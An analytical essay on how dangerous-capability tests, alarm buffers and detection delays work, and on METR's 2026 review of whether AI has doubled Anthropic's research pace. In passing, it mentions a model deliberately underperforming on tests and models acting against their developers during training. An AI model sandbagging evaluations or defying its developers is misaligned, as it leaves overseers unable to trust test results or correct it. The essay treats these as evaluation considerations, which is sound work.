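Tests at fixed intervals can miss the buffer. Suppose a company measures a dangerous ability with a quantity, such as time horizon, that doubles every four months, and tests its models every six months. The quantity grows 2.8-fold between tests, so if the dangerous level is twice the alarm level, the buffer lasts only four months. If a model passes the alarm level less than two months after a test, a successor reaches the dangerous level before the next test. If models are equally likely to pass the alarm level at any time between tests, this happens a third of the time.

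To be sure of a warning, the buffer has to be at least

B = 2^((T + L)/d)

where T is the time between tests, L is the time the company needs to put safeguards in place, and d is the doubling time. With tests every six months, three months of preparation and a doubling time of four months, B is about 4.8. If progress became twice as fast, B would be about 23. For a danger that begins with tasks of 160 hours, a month of human work, the alarm would then have to sound at tasks of about seven hours, a level that the best models passed early in 2026.

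The speed of research therefore affects every buffer a company has set, whether for hacking, biology or anything else. Faster progress leads to earlier tests if the company spaces them by effective compute, but not if it spaces them by months.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on regular reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz describes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of planned safety work. He reads these as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time rather than a set of commitments. The version in effect since July also has an early warning threshold for automated research, based on how fast the company's models are improving.

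### Three ways a warning can turn out

Barnett and Thiergart describe three scenarios. In the intended one, testers detect the precursor early enough for the company to add safeguards. In another, the precursor appears first, but the gap is smaller than expected and the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. In the last, both abilities appear together, so there is no warning period. This could happen if a third factor produced both, such as a better elicitation method that improved performance on easy and hard tasks at once.

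Results from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks resemble these scenarios. The step count on The Last Ones gave about two months' warning, but Zero Energy gave none before GPT-6 Astra solved it. The Zero Energy results don't show whether there was no precursor or whether one appeared and passed between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Testing versions saved during GPT-6 Astra's training might have settled this.

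A defender of buffers can reply that a company can make up for infrequent tests by testing more often or widening the buffer. The problem of missing precursors is harder to fix. Some precursors have to come first, because a model can't complete a 32-step attack without being able to do the first 16 steps. But the time between the precursor and the full capability isn't fixed, and could be a single generation of models.

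A better reply is that a company worried only about misuse may not need advance warning. Barnett and Thiergart's exception for misuse also covers abilities that appear suddenly, since thorough tests after training could detect them before release. The exception doesn't cover models that act against their developers' wishes, because these could cause harm during training or internal use. Automated research raises the same difficulty. A model speeds up its developer's work as soon as staff start using it, often months before release, so the speedup may have begun before the company runs the release tests meant to warn of it.

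### How late a test detects a crossing

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It assumes that testers can rank all their tests on a single scale, y, by the severity of the danger each one detects. At time t, the AI model's true level is yₜ, and it fails every test above that level. Tests below that level detect the danger only some of the time, and the sensitivity r(y) is the rate at which they do so around level y. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the most severe level that any test detected, so it is a lower bound on yₜ.

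For the estimate to be no higher than some level x, every test between x and yₜ has to miss. In a thin slice of the scale with width du, the chance of a detection is r(u)du. Multiplying together the chances of a miss in every slice gives

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to yₜ

The chance that testers have noticed a model crossing a threshold y\* is therefore one minus this expression, with x set to y\*. If r has the same value k everywhere, it is

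1 − e^(−k(yₜ − y\*))

The chance of detection is zero at the moment of crossing. Suppose one unit on the scale is a doubling of ability and k is 2. The chance of detection is then 63% half a doubling after the crossing, 86% after one doubling and 95% after one and a half. If ability doubles every four months, testers would have to wait six months after the crossing to be 95% likely to have noticed it.

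A buffer gives this delay time to pass before models become dangerous. In the same example, if the alarm level is one doubling below the dangerous level, there is an 86% chance that the alarm will sound before a model becomes dangerous. A fourfold buffer raises this to 98%. But if no test measures anything above the alarm level, r is zero there, so the alarm never sounds and the estimate falls further behind with every new model.

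These percentages are optimistic because the formula treats misses at different levels as independent. A poor harness, or a model that deliberately underperforms, could make all the tests fail together, and in that case adding more tests would help little. No one knows the value of k for a real set of tests either. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it will usually be hard to quantify the distribution accurately, so their model is more useful for comparing ways of spending a testing budget than for predicting an actual delay.

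In simulations by Bova and colleagues, testing failed when testers underestimated the danger or noticed late that models had crossed a threshold. The causes were uncertainty about how fast capabilities change and competition between companies. Competition can prevent testers from building up enough resources, or prevent anyone from acting on a good estimate. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate of ability and much more severe ones. The nearer tests track steady progress, and the severe ones limit how late testers can be if models improve faster than expected.

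### A threshold for speed

Anthropic's early warning threshold concerns the speed of its own progress. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the July policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold. First, it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

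A rate of progress takes longer to measure than a single model's ability because it requires results from several models over several months. If a company's models had been gaining 14 points a year on an index like Epoch's and the pace doubled, the newest model after three months would be 3.5 points above the old trend. That is about the width of the margin of error Epoch gives for a single model, so the doubling would be hard to distinguish from one unusually good model. This is presumably why the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed.

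Anthropic's early arguments that the danger was low rested partly on a survey of staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR further objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it.

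In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, using a figure the company had published. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown as much. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and the one about code quality is easy to doubt because AI models can write long-winded code cheaply.

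In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

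Results in the same report suggest that a general index could miss part of the change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz compares an unreleased model, Model 2, with Anthropic's earlier ones. On the company's general index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it the usual range of general skills.

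In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 raised the estimate to about 1.7. Both figures were below the policy's factor of two, although "1.5 or more" could include a speed-up of two or greater.

| Estimate, 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | less than 2 |
| Anthropic's August risk report, private version | just below 2 |
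| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, from benchmark scores, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement, November | about 2 (plausibly 1.3–3) |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The public statement in August was about how much AI was speeding up research, while METR's benchmark figure includes faster progress from any cause.

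### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, headcounts, internal surveys and records of the company's spending on running AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though the companies it has worked with have given it access and free use of their models.

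METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's ratio of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. If the old pace was 14 points a year, the two ratios differ by about 2.8 points after a year. An error of that size in the scores of the last few models could therefore account for the difference.

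The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR says it could have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, and lists reasons why it might have been. The policy sets a stricter baseline, which is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. If progress in some earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio under the policy would be about 1.6.

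More broadly, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project agreed, but some disagreements remained. METR had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, which grows at its own pace.

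### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A steeper line could have several causes, and the benchmark scores can't separate them. Based on Anthropic's records, METR is confident that growth in training compute didn't speed up, which rules out one cause. The remaining possibilities are AI assistance and other influences on Anthropic's research. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

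Infobae reports that METR estimates AI's share of the speedup at around 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. If the contributions simply add and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. A strict reader of the policy could therefore argue that AI hasn't doubled the speed of progress even if that speed has doubled. The policy's second condition is looser, requiring only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI.

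There is little public evidence for the 80%. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and rarely did research on its own. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

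METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had made a similar complaint about an earlier survey, asking exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

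The stronger evidence is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR could disclose only that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

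Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for withholding particular methods, but a weaker one for withholding figures on staff or results, from which a rival would learn less.

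How much weight outsiders should give the hidden evidence depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion even if that conclusion were false. METR's initial doubts count in its favour, because it wasn't trying to confirm something it already believed. It also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected and analysed data and commented on the findings. That helped METR understand the data but could also have led it to share their assumptions.

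### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may plausibly have crossed the threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But it found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

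If we treat METR's interval for the benchmark slope as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. If Anthropic acted only when its best estimate passed two, it would still be waiting. If it acted as soon as it couldn't rule out a factor of two, it would have acted in August, when it called that plausible in a private report. An early warning is most useful under the second standard, which Anthropic used for biology when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

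Cotra argues that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. A model's capability depends on training compute and methods, so if growth in compute hasn't changed, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods contributed half of the original progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

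Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments grows as before, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to be perhaps 10 times as productive by now.

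Cotra points out that this is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the agreement is weak support because neither number is reliable. Her estimate depends heavily on the assumed exponent. If the rate of discovery were proportional to labour to the power of 0.7, for example, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 2.7 to 4.8.

Cotra argues that if AI keeps speeding up the research that improves AI, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Her own calculation also gives a reason to doubt this, because AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and progress accelerates further only if that help grows faster than ideas get harder to find. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the review and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

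Sceptics can point out that the index contains mostly checkable tasks, and METR accepts that this may exaggerate the acceleration. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with records from Google and OpenAI, described earlier, is a reason to take this seriously, because models were much less reliable on the companies' own tasks. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work wouldn't affect METR's ratio, since it would apply equally before and after October 2025. But if the gap widened as companies trained their models on more checkable tasks, scores would accelerate more than useful ability.

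Some evidence points the other way. Model 2 barely improved on the general index but did much better on the test of research work, and METR notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. The sceptics' case would be strongest if Anthropic's records showed that the share of research tasks its agents complete reliably had stayed flat while the index accelerated. METR had internal documents on what agents contributed by themselves, but the public can't use them to check this.

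### What public results would have shown

The change would have been hard to see from public results alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz observes that the scores of released models are also consistent with a single jump from Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks only the results from internal models rule this out. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

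Public data can reveal an acceleration in AI capabilities if it is large and lasts long enough. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of an acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, during METR's baseline period. Someone who saw only the steeper public trend could easily have misidentified its cause.

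The three internal models in METR's data finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, and Anthropic had released none of them when the report appeared. An outsider plotting public scores in early November would have missed up to four months of progress at the new pace, equivalent to about eight months at the old one. METR's review took 11 weeks, and at least one of the three models finished training during that time. A buffer for this threshold has to cover both the length of a review and the interval between reviews.

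Outsiders could not have determined the cause of a speedup from benchmark scores, however long they waited, because the scores would show the same trend whether AI, extra staff or more computing power caused it. Separating these causes requires a company's internal records. Outside reviewers can see those records only if the company invites them, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

Anthropic could reduce this dependence by publishing the redacted figures once other companies' models had overtaken the ones they describe. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic and where the company stands against its policy. That report would be much easier to check if it gave every internal model's index score and the date its training ended, because others could then calculate the slope themselves.
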